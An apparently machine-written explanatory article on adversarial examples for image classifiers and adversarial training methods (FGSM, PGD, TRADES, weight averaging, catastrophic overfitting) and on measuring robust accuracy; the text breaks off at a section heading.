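# Adversarial training against adversarial examples, and its evaluation by the lowest accuracy an attacker can force

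## Adversarial examples and what an attacker is allowed to do

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. A model with only ordinary training can label nearly every photograph in a test correctly, then fail on the same photographs after someone alters them too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training trains the model on these altered photographs, with their correct labels, and keeps generating new ones as the model changes. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the method, lists uses as different as malware detection and speech synthesis, but researchers developed the method on image classifiers, where the measurements are best.

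A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, the input is a row of numbers giving the brightness of each colour at each pixel, and the labels might be "cat" or "truck". A neural network classifier computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss, which is large when the correct label scores badly. To do this, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The same method can be used to calculate how a small change in each pixel would change the loss while the weights stay fixed. The results for all the pixels form the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and most attacks start from this gradient.

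An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The change is called the perturbation and is written δ, so an original image x becomes x + δ. The change has to be slight because if a person would also name a different object after the alteration, the model is not mistaken in changing its answer.

### How researchers found the effect

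The idea of adversarial examples is older than modern image recognition. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points to work from 2004 on fooling the simple classifiers in spam filters. It credits two groups with independently finding, in 2013, that gradients make the search for such inputs efficient. One group's paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, the date of the online copy), studied security classifiers that separate malicious samples from harmless ones. The other's, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), studied deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples".

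Szegedy and colleagues wrote the search as an optimisation problem. Take a classifier f, an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and some wrong label l. Then

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=l, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^m$$

The problem is to find the smallest change that makes the classifier answer l while keeping every pixel value within the legal range. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so the researchers used a standard optimiser to get close. It worked on every sample and every network they tried, including AlexNet, which had won the best-known image recognition contest the year before. They altered photographs that AlexNet had recognised correctly until it labelled every one "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an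 ordinary image file.

The harm an adversarial perturbation does to these networks comes much more from its direction than from its size, as a comparison with random noise shows. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 brought accuracy to 0%. Random sampling around an image will almost never find a harmful direction.

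They also found that adversarial examples carry over from one model to another, even to a network trained on a separate set of images. Depending on the pair of models, the second model misclassified between 2% and 87% of the examples built against the first.

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple arithmetic explanation. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may shift each value by at most ε can shift it up where the weight is positive and down where the weight is negative. Every shift then increases the total, which rises by εmn, where m is now the average size of a weight. The individual shifts stay tiny however large the image is, but their combined effect grows with the number of values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values,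 so if ε is 8/255, the total rises by about 96m. Changing 96 values with average-sized positive weights from black to full brightness would have the same effect. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and if the weights are all of similar size, they typically move the total by less than 2m.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to it for the same trick to work. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one gradient calculation:

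$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here J is the loss, θ is the weights and y is the correct label. The attack moves each pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In the paper's best-known example, changing the pixel values in a panda image by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image makes the network GoogLeNet label it "gibbon". On a standard photograph collection, rescaled, the attack with ε at 0.1 made a network misclassify 87.15% of the images and assign an average probability of 96.6% to its wrong answers.

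It is still debatable whether near-linearity is the main cause. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible cause, that classifiers rely on image features that don't match human perception. Theorists are still working on the question, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports roughly the result its title describes. For defenders, the practical lesson of 2014 was that anyone with the model and a few lines of code could carry out the attack.

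### The threat model

An attacker who uses adversarial examples changes the model's inputs after training but does not change the model itself. Security researchers call this evasion, and adversarial training is a defence against it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data. For instance, they might add a small patch to some of the images and change their labels, so that the trained model links the patch to a label the attacker chose. In a privacy attack, the attacker queries the model to learn something about the training data, such as whether it included a particular person's record.

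Even within evasion, "robust" means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It insists on a threat model because a claim about a defence has to be falsifiable, a requirement borrowed from the philosophy of science. Without one, either no experiment could refute the claim or a trivial one could. For example, an attacker allowed to replace the photograph of the panda with a photograph of a gibbon will change any decent classifier's answer.

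An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one specific wrong answer (a targeted attack, like the ostriches). Sometimes only one kind of error is useful to the attacker. A malware writer, for example, wants a detector to classify their program as harmless and has no use for the opposite mistake.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights and the details of any defence, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers. Although companies rarely give attackers their weights, white-box access is the most common assumption in robustness research because it allows the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measurement, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains.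 A model that withstands an attacker who knows everything will also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold. Carlini and colleagues also cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the system works.

Keeping the model secret would offer little protection. A black-box attacker can train a substitute model, build adversarial examples against it, and expect some of them to fool the target too. The attacker can also query the target directly, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods that do this typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

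### Measuring the permitted change

The remaining part of the threat model is the change itself. Researchers put a number on its size with a norm, a rule that turns the whole list of pixel changes into one figure, and then set a limit on that figure. The limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. (Privacy research uses the same letter for an unrelated quantity.) Two norms dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

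The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, which combines the changes over the whole image.

What counts as small depends on the images, and most published numbers come from a few public collections. CIFAR-10, put together by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck, with 10,000 set aside for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in 100 classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples. ImageNet is far larger, with millions of images in hundreds of categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest based on it.

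The usual ℓ∞ budget for both CIFAR collections is 8/255. Image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to eight steps. A pixel value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. A value of 3 can become anything from 0 to 11, because the result must still be a valid image. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, raising some and lowering others. The usual budget for ImageNet is half as large, 4/255.

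The common ℓ2 budget for the CIFAR collections is 0.5. An attacker could use all of it to move one value by 127 steps, or spread it evenly and move every value by a little over two. The first change exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. Moving every value by eight steps is allowed under the ℓ∞ budget but has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Neither budget contains the other, so a result under one norm does not settle anything about the other. An attacker who exceeds the stated budget has not broken the defence.

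*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which adopted these limits for a public leaderboard of robust models, explains that researchers chose them so that no permitted change alters the true label. An eight-step change, for example, does not turn a frog into a truck. The test can therefore use the original label as the right answer for each altered image, without anyone having to check it.

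Real attackers need not keep to a norm limit. Researchers have fooled classifiers by putting stickers on a road sign and by wearing printed spectacle frames. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, which found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that had left the detector uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, without using any optimisation. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum, because a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones. This is a good reason to take failures seriously, but a much weaker reason to consider a model safe when it succeeds. Even the minimum has proved hard to reach. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, counts small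 perturbations among the field's "toy" problems and still describes progress on them as slow.

### Accuracy with and without an attacker

Clean accuracy, which is what people usually mean by a classifier's accuracy, is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation the attacker is allowed, so one successful perturbation is enough for an input to count as wrong. Researchers in the field mostly use the term "robust accuracy", but some readers will see it called "minimum achievable utility". That is a fair description if utility means the share of answers a classifier gets right, because robust accuracy is the lowest share an attacker can force within the rules.

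Such a strict standard is useful even to someone who expects no attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million random trials has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, but a deliberate search for the worst case may find it.

A network can have high clean accuracy and almost no accuracy under attack. RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues founded, is the most widely used standardized benchmark of adversarial robustness, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). It tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In April 2026 its CIFAR-10 table for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 had 99 rows, and the last was a network with ordinary training and no defence. That network's clean accuracy was 94.78%, higher than that of nearly every defended model in the table, but its accuracy under AutoAttack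 was 0.0%.

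## How adversarial training works

Ordinary training lowers a network's average loss over a set of images. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause on each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote that goal as a formula that researchers still use:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

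The innermost term, L(f_θ(x + δ), y), is the loss of a network with weights θ on the altered image x + δ, whose correct label is y. The max is the highest loss that any perturbation δ within the budget ε can cause. The 𝔼 is the average of this highest loss over images and labels from D, the source of the data. In practice, the average is over the training set. The min means that training seeks the weights that make this average as low as possible. If ε is 0, the attacker can't change the image, and the formula describes ordinary training.

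The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. If the maximum loss on an image over all allowed perturbations is below log 2, then p stays above one half for every such perturbation, and no attacker within the budget can change the answer. This holds even for attack methods not yet invented, which is why Mądry and colleagues preferred this goal to defending against a list of known attacks. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on a search that finds a damaging perturbation but may miss the worst one.

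### One training step

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It applies the fast gradient sign method repeatedly, in small steps:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and proj is the projection, which moves any value that has left the budget back to the nearest limit. (The search climbs the loss. The name says "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

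Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe a 10-step attack as common practice for CIFAR-10. They use steps of 2/255 and the usual budget of 8/255. With those settings, a training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Add a random perturbation within the budget to each image.
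3. Keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, and move each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original, or outside the legal range of brightness.
5. Do steps 3 and 4 ten times in all.
6. Compute the loss on the resulting images with their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.

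A pixel value of 100, for example, has to stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing towards a brighter pixel, the value goes to 105, 107 and then 109, and the projection returns it to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign, which can happen because the other 3,071 values are moving too. Ten steps of 2 can cover 20 levels, so even a value that starts at 92 can reach 108.

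After the weight update, the training program throws the perturbed images away. When the same photograph comes up again, the weights have changed, so the program searches for a new perturbation from a new random start. Training on a fixed set of adversarial examples would only make the network resist attacks on its earlier weights.

### A linear example

For a linear classifier with two inputs, the whole calculation fits on paper. Let the weights be w = (2, −1), and let the classifier answer +1 if the weighted sum w·x is positive and −1 if it is negative. The input is x = (0.5, 0.3) and the correct label is y = +1. The margin, y times the weighted sum, is

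$$2(0.5) - 1(0.3) = 0.7$$

A positive margin means a correct answer. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the worst perturbation is δ = (−ε, +ε). It lowers the first input, whose weight is 2, and raises the second, whose weight is −1, so the margin falls by 2ε + ε = 3ε. The 3 is the sum of the weights' absolute values, |2| + |−1|.

With ε = 0.1, the input becomes (0.4, 0.4) and the margin falls to 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the classifier is still correct. With ε = 0.3, the input becomes (0.2, 0.6) and the margin is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier gets it wrong. The answer flips once ε exceeds 0.7/3, or about 0.23.

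For a linear classifier, one step of the fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst case, because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. At ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error to 99%.

The training loss here is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−m), where m is the margin. With a learning rate of 1, one training step on an example with label +1 adds the input times 1/(1 + e^m) to the weights. At ε = 0.3, adversarial training uses the perturbed input (0.2, 0.6), whose margin of −0.2 gives a multiplier of about 0.55 and new weights of roughly (2.11, −0.67). Ordinary training uses the original input, whose margin of 0.7 gives a multiplier of about 0.33 and new weights of roughly (2.17, −0.90).

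The adversarial update raises the margin on the original input to 0.85, and the ordinary update raises it to 0.81. The difference is larger under attack because the adversarial update shrinks the sum of the weights' sizes from 3 to 2.78, while the ordinary update increases it to 3.07. As a result, the adversarial update raises the worst-case margin from −0.2 to 0.02, just enough for a correct answer, but the ordinary update raises it only to −0.11.

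A standard technique called L1 weight decay also shrinks the weights, by adding a penalty on their total size to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that in adversarial training the penalty is inside the loss, so it fades once the classifier gets an example right by a wide margin, whereas weight decay keeps shrinking the weights regardless. On handwritten digits, they could train a deep network adversarially at ε = 0.25, while a weight decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck with more than 5% error on its training set.

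### Why the update follows the gradient at the worst perturbation

The update in the example treated (0.2, 0.6) as an ordinary input and ignored the fact that the attacker will respond to the new weights. This looks like a mistake, since the worst perturbation depends on the weights. For the linear classifier, it is easy to check that it isn't one. The worst-case margin is

$$0.5w_1 + 0.3w_2 - 0.3\,(|w_1| + |w_2|)$$

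and as long as w₁ is positive and w₂ negative, this equals 0.2w₁ + 0.6w₂. The coefficients are the perturbed input. Differentiating the formula with the attacker's response built in gives the same direction as holding the perturbation fixed.

Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, extends this to other functions. If the loss is smooth in the weights and has a single worst perturbation δ*, then

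$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) = \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x+\delta^*), y)$$

A small change in the weights may slightly shift the worst perturbation, δ*, but near a maximum a small shift barely changes the loss. The training program can therefore find δ*, hold it fixed and take an ordinary gradient step on the weights.

Deep networks break the theorem's conditions in several ways. Common network components make the loss non-smooth at some points, though Mądry and colleagues argued that training will almost never land exactly on one. A more serious problem is that PGD finds only a local maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem then does not strictly apply, though training works well in practice. Mądry and colleagues partly answered this by pointing out that a local maximum is the true maximum within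 some smaller region, so the update lowers the loss on the adversarial example the search found, but not necessarily on the one it missed. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that a poor inner solution can even give a gradient of zero, which halts training when it should continue.

Even when the search finds a worst perturbation, training on it can raise the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had derived a corollary stating that the gradient at any worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers this loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. The corollary can fail when several perturbations are equally bad. Suppose there are two, A and B, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). A step against A's gradient lowers the loss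 at A at a rate of 1 but raises the loss at B at a rate of 2, so the worst-case loss goes up, however small the step. The direction (−1, −3) would lower both losses, but finding it requires knowing about both perturbations. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that making a model less sensitive to one adversarial example does not guarantee that it becomes less sensitive to the others.

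Latorre and colleagues developed a training method that combines the gradients from several perturbations. On CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages. But PGD training still did better for networks with the most common components, and they wrote that current theory could not explain why. The case for following the gradient at the PGD perturbation is therefore now mostly empirical, because the proof that supports it in simple cases fails in large networks, where the update still works.

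### From one step to many

Szegedy and colleagues tried mixing adversarial examples into the training data in 2013, but their optimiser was too slow for this to be practical. The fast gradient sign method made it practical by computing each perturbation in a single gradient step. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train a network on the average of its losses on the original and perturbed images, recomputing the perturbations as the network changed. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, this reduced the error on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size instead gave an error of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another.

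Accuracy on unaltered digits also improved slightly, so the method seemed to have no drawback. However, the test used the same one-step attack as the training.

Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with PGD and tested with a stronger search than they used in training. On CIFAR-10, they trained with 7 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, both on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and tested with 20 steps. The table shows the accuracy of their larger network after three kinds of training.

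| Training | No attack | One-step attack | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

One-step training produced a network that resisted the one-step attack very well but had no resistance to PGD. It even classified 95.1% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 90.3% of the clean ones. A real attack should never raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Mądry and colleagues explain that a single step produces a very restricted set of perturbations, to which the network can overfit. Since the attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, the pattern it adds can reveal the label.

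Of the three kinds of training, only PGD training gave real protection against PGD. It did better still on handwritten digits, even with the much larger budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, reaching 98.8% accuracy without an attack and 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starts. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

They also had evidence that PGD searched well enough to be used in training. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the searches ended at points far apart but with similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and therefore that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. The experiment could not rule out an isolated perturbation with a much higher loss that the searches had missed.

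Network size also mattered, because a network has to give the same answer for every change to an image that the budget allows, and this takes a more complicated boundary between classes than separating the original images. Very small networks gave every image the same label after PGD training, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. On CIFAR-10, narrowing the network to a tenth of its width lowered accuracy to 79.4% on clean images and 43.7% against 20-step PGD.

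### TRADES

PGD training in its basic form never shows the network an unaltered image. TRADES, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced, uses both versions of each image and lets the developer choose how much each one counts. The idea comes from splitting the errors under attack into two groups. Some images the network gets wrong without any attack, which is the natural error. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the boundary between classes that an allowed perturbation can push them across. This is the boundary error. TRADES has one term for each, and *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) writes the loss as

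$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L_{\text{CE}}(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

L_CE is the usual loss, −log p, on the unaltered image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are the same. The inner search now looks for the perturbation that changes the network's output most, whether or not the original output was correct, instead of the one that makes the correct label least likely.

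β sets the balance between the clean term and the divergence. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. The clean term is −log 0.9, about 0.11, and the divergence is about 0.23. With β = 1, the two add up to 0.33. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues use, the divergence contributes 1.13 of a total of 1.24, so training will mostly make the output more stable. With β = 0, the loss is the same as in ordinary training. If β is very large, a network can get a low loss with a stable but useless output that is nearly the same for every image.

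Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, used PGD training and TRADES to train a ResNet-18, a common image network with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10. PGD training gave 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% under AutoAttack. TRADES gave 79.67% and 47.62%, so it lost a little over three points of clean accuracy and gained just under one point of robustness. On a larger network, TRADES lost about two points of clean accuracy and again gained just under one point of robustness.

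### Robust overfitting

When TRADES came out, its advantage over PGD training looked much bigger than that, but most of the difference turned out to depend on when training stopped. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on the test images throughout training. Accuracy against a 10-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on the perturbed training images continued to decrease, which means the network was overfitting to the training images.

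Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. It surprised people because it is rare in ordinary deep networks, which developers usually train for as long as is practical while test accuracy holds steady or improves. With adversarial training, Rice and colleagues found the decline on every dataset they tried and under both norms. On CIFAR-100 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.4%. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to an average of 14.5%, with large swings between epochs.

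The remedy is early stopping, which means saving the network at intervals and keeping the version that is most robust on images outside the training set. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 56.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the published 56.6% for TRADES. TRADES also lost robustness with longer training, falling to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues ran it to the end. The published comparison was between an early-stopped TRADES network and a PGD network that had trained for too long. Both peak figures are slightly too high because they come from the checkpoints that did best on the test images. A fair procedure picks the checkpoint with a separate validation set.

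Rice and colleagues also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, networks of different sizes, penalties on large weights and several ways of varying the training images. None of these did better than early stopping alone. Training on additional unlabelled images was the one partial exception, with a better peak at some epochs but wildly varying results. Goodfellow and colleagues had run into a version of the problem in 2014. Their ordinary validation error had levelled off while the adversarial validation error had not, and they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop training.

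### Weight averaging

Developers can get much of the benefit of more elaborate methods by averaging the network's weights over the course of training. After every step, the training program updates a second set of weights, w̄, which plays no part in the training itself:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow \tau\,\bar{w} + (1-\tau)\,w$$

Bartoldson and colleagues set τ, the decay rate of the weight average, to 0.995, so the weights from 200 steps ago count about 37% as much as the newest ones. Each training step moves the weights in a slightly different direction, depending on which images are in the batch and which perturbations the search found. The average smooths out these movements, and the developer tests and uses the averaged network. Averaging adds negligible computation.

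In a table of CIFAR-10 results compiled by Wang and colleagues, PGD training with weight averaging reaches 83.50% clean accuracy and 49.89% under AutoAttack. The table also lists ten methods from 2020 to 2025, most of them much more complicated. Six of the ten have lower robust accuracy than this simple combination, and the best is less than one point above it. The figures come from different papers with different settings, so small differences mean little, but a new method should have to beat PGD training with averaging and early stopping, not PGD training alone.

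### The cost of a step and the collapse of cheap training

With the TRADES loss, a training step that uses a 10-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, each of which turns an image into an output. Computing the gradient with respect to the weights takes the equivalent of about two more forward passes, so an ordinary step takes 3. Each PGD step in the attack takes a forward pass and a gradient with respect to the pixels only, which is about as much computation as another forward pass, so ten PGD steps take 20. The TRADES search also needs the output on the clean image, which adds 1, and the weight update takes 6 because it involves two versions of every image. The total is 27, or nine times the 3 for an ordinary step. Plain PGD training, which doesn't use the clean image, would take about 23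 by the same count.

A one-step attack would reduce the total to about 5, so researchers have kept returning to one-step training despite its failure in 2017. With some care, it can work for a while. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method. Its accuracy against 10-step PGD rose to roughly 45% over about 20 epochs, then dropped to 0.5% within a single epoch. The network still resisted the one-step attack, so the problem wasn't visible in the training loop. Researchers call this sudden drop catastrophic overfitting. It differs from robust overfitting, which is gradual and also affects PGD training.

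Pan repeated the run and saved the network every few dozen batches to see what happened during the drop. The main fall took only 75 batches. In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy against PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same interval, the one-step perturbation's direction became unrelated to the direction PGD would take. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. By then the one-step attack was doing no damage, and the network was in effect training on clean images. A PGD attack with only three steps of 2/255 was too weak to reveal the collapse and showed robust accuracy rising to 86%.

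In one of the competing explanations for the collapse, Pan argues that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss. Averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy against PGD throughout the collapse, so Pan moved in small steps from them to the collapsed weights, measuring training loss and robustness along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. The collapsed network did not have a lower training loss, but once the weights had drifted there, the loss did almost nothing to move them back.

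*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a poisoning attack, with the one-step perturbation as the planted pattern. This fits well with Mądry and colleagues' finding that their one-step network did better on attacked images than on clean ones. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, and connects robust overfitting to a slower loss of the same features. These accounts may well be compatible, since Pan describes how the weights move and the others describe what the network has learned or forgotten.

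Most remedies change the attack. *SORA* (2026) surveys them and also proposes its own method. Some add random noise before the gradient step, following the finding that random starts can prevent the collapse. Others adjust the step size during training or start from perturbations that worked in earlier epochs. Pan observes that the failure has returned in another form after each new fix.

Pan's own remedy uses the averaged weights. After each epoch, the training program measures accuracy against 10-step PGD on validation images, which most developers already do to choose a checkpoint. If accuracy has fallen too far below its best value, the program replaces the current weights with the average. These resets are not enough for plain one-step training, because the average eventually drifts too. The method also needs a loss that keeps the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images close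 together. With that loss, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets and none collapsed with them. The networks trained with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the method reached 27.15%, a quarter of a percentage point more than multi-step training, with roughly half the computation. If these results hold on larger datasets, the method will make one-step training reliable.

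### Two variants from 2026

Researchers continue to publish changes to the basic method. Two examples from 2026 illustrate these changes and the usual size of their gains.

Wang and colleagues based their method, RAAT, on an experiment with training images near the boundary between classes, meaning those that the network classified correctly but an attacker could flip with a tenth of the allowed perturbation. Varying how strongly they perturbed these images during training made almost no difference to the final robustness, although a moderate perturbation improved clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbation on all the other images badly damaged robustness. RAAT therefore uses a smaller, fixed perturbation on the images near the boundary. It also makes two variants of each image, for example by cropping it differently, perturbs both and blends the results. An added loss term trains the network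 to make its output on the blend match the same blend of its outputs on the two unperturbed variants.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, RAAT reached 47.94% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.69% on clean images, compared with 46.74% and 82.92% for plain PGD training. Improving both at once is unusual. But the older method from *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, which also trains the model to give matching outputs on two variants of an image, reached 47.72% and 83.42% in the same comparison. RAAT's 0.22-point lead in robustness over that method is within the variation between runs.

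A3, introduced in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026), changes the network instead of the perturbations. It adds a small module that rescales the activations, the numbers one layer passes to the next. For each image, the module computes scaling factors between 0 and 1, which can turn the activations down or, with the sign reversed, turn them up. During training, the loss includes a penalty whenever the turned-down version does worse on a perturbed image than the turned-up version. After training, the module only turns activations down. It adds about 2% more weights to a ResNet-18.

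With A3, accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD rose from 49.12% to 58.66%. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 44.28% to 47.28%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.04% to 84.37%. Switching off the rescaling module in the trained network lowered accuracy against PGD by about seven points, to 51.56%, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by only about half a point, to 46.72%. Most of the improvement under AutoAttack therefore came from training with the extra penalties. The rescaling itself seems mainly to make the network harder for PGD to search, which helps little against stronger attacks.

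The baselines in the two papers also differ by more than RAAT gained. Plain PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 46.74% under AutoAttack for Wang and colleagues and 44.28% for Gonçalves and colleagues. A gain of a point or two is therefore meaningful only when the baseline uses the same code and training schedule.

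## Robust accuracy: the lowest accuracy an attacker can force

The A3 network kept 58.66% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 47.28% under AutoAttack, with the same weights and budget. A network has only one robust accuracy for a given budget and set of test images, so the PGD figure must be at least 11 points too high. The AutoAttack figure may be too high as well, because no practical test measures the robust accuracy of a large network exactly.

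For a classifier f and N test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, the definition is

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the classifier labels the perturbed image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The min takes the worst result over all allowed perturbations, so an image scores 1 only if the classifier gets it right under every one of them. The average comes last, which means that the attacker may choose a different perturbation for each image. (The definition assumes that the original label still fits after any allowed change, which is not quite true of every test image.)

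Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always choose δ = 0. It also can't rise as ε grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation in a smaller one.

Both facts help catch faulty tests, such as the one-step attack that raised the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' one-step network. Carlini and colleagues recommend several such checks. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, for example, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing. With no limit, the attack should fool the classifier on every image. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) found a violation in the published results of DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences. On handwritten digits, an attacker with a budget of 0.6 succeeded less often than one with a budget of 0.2.

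### Every attack gives an upper bound

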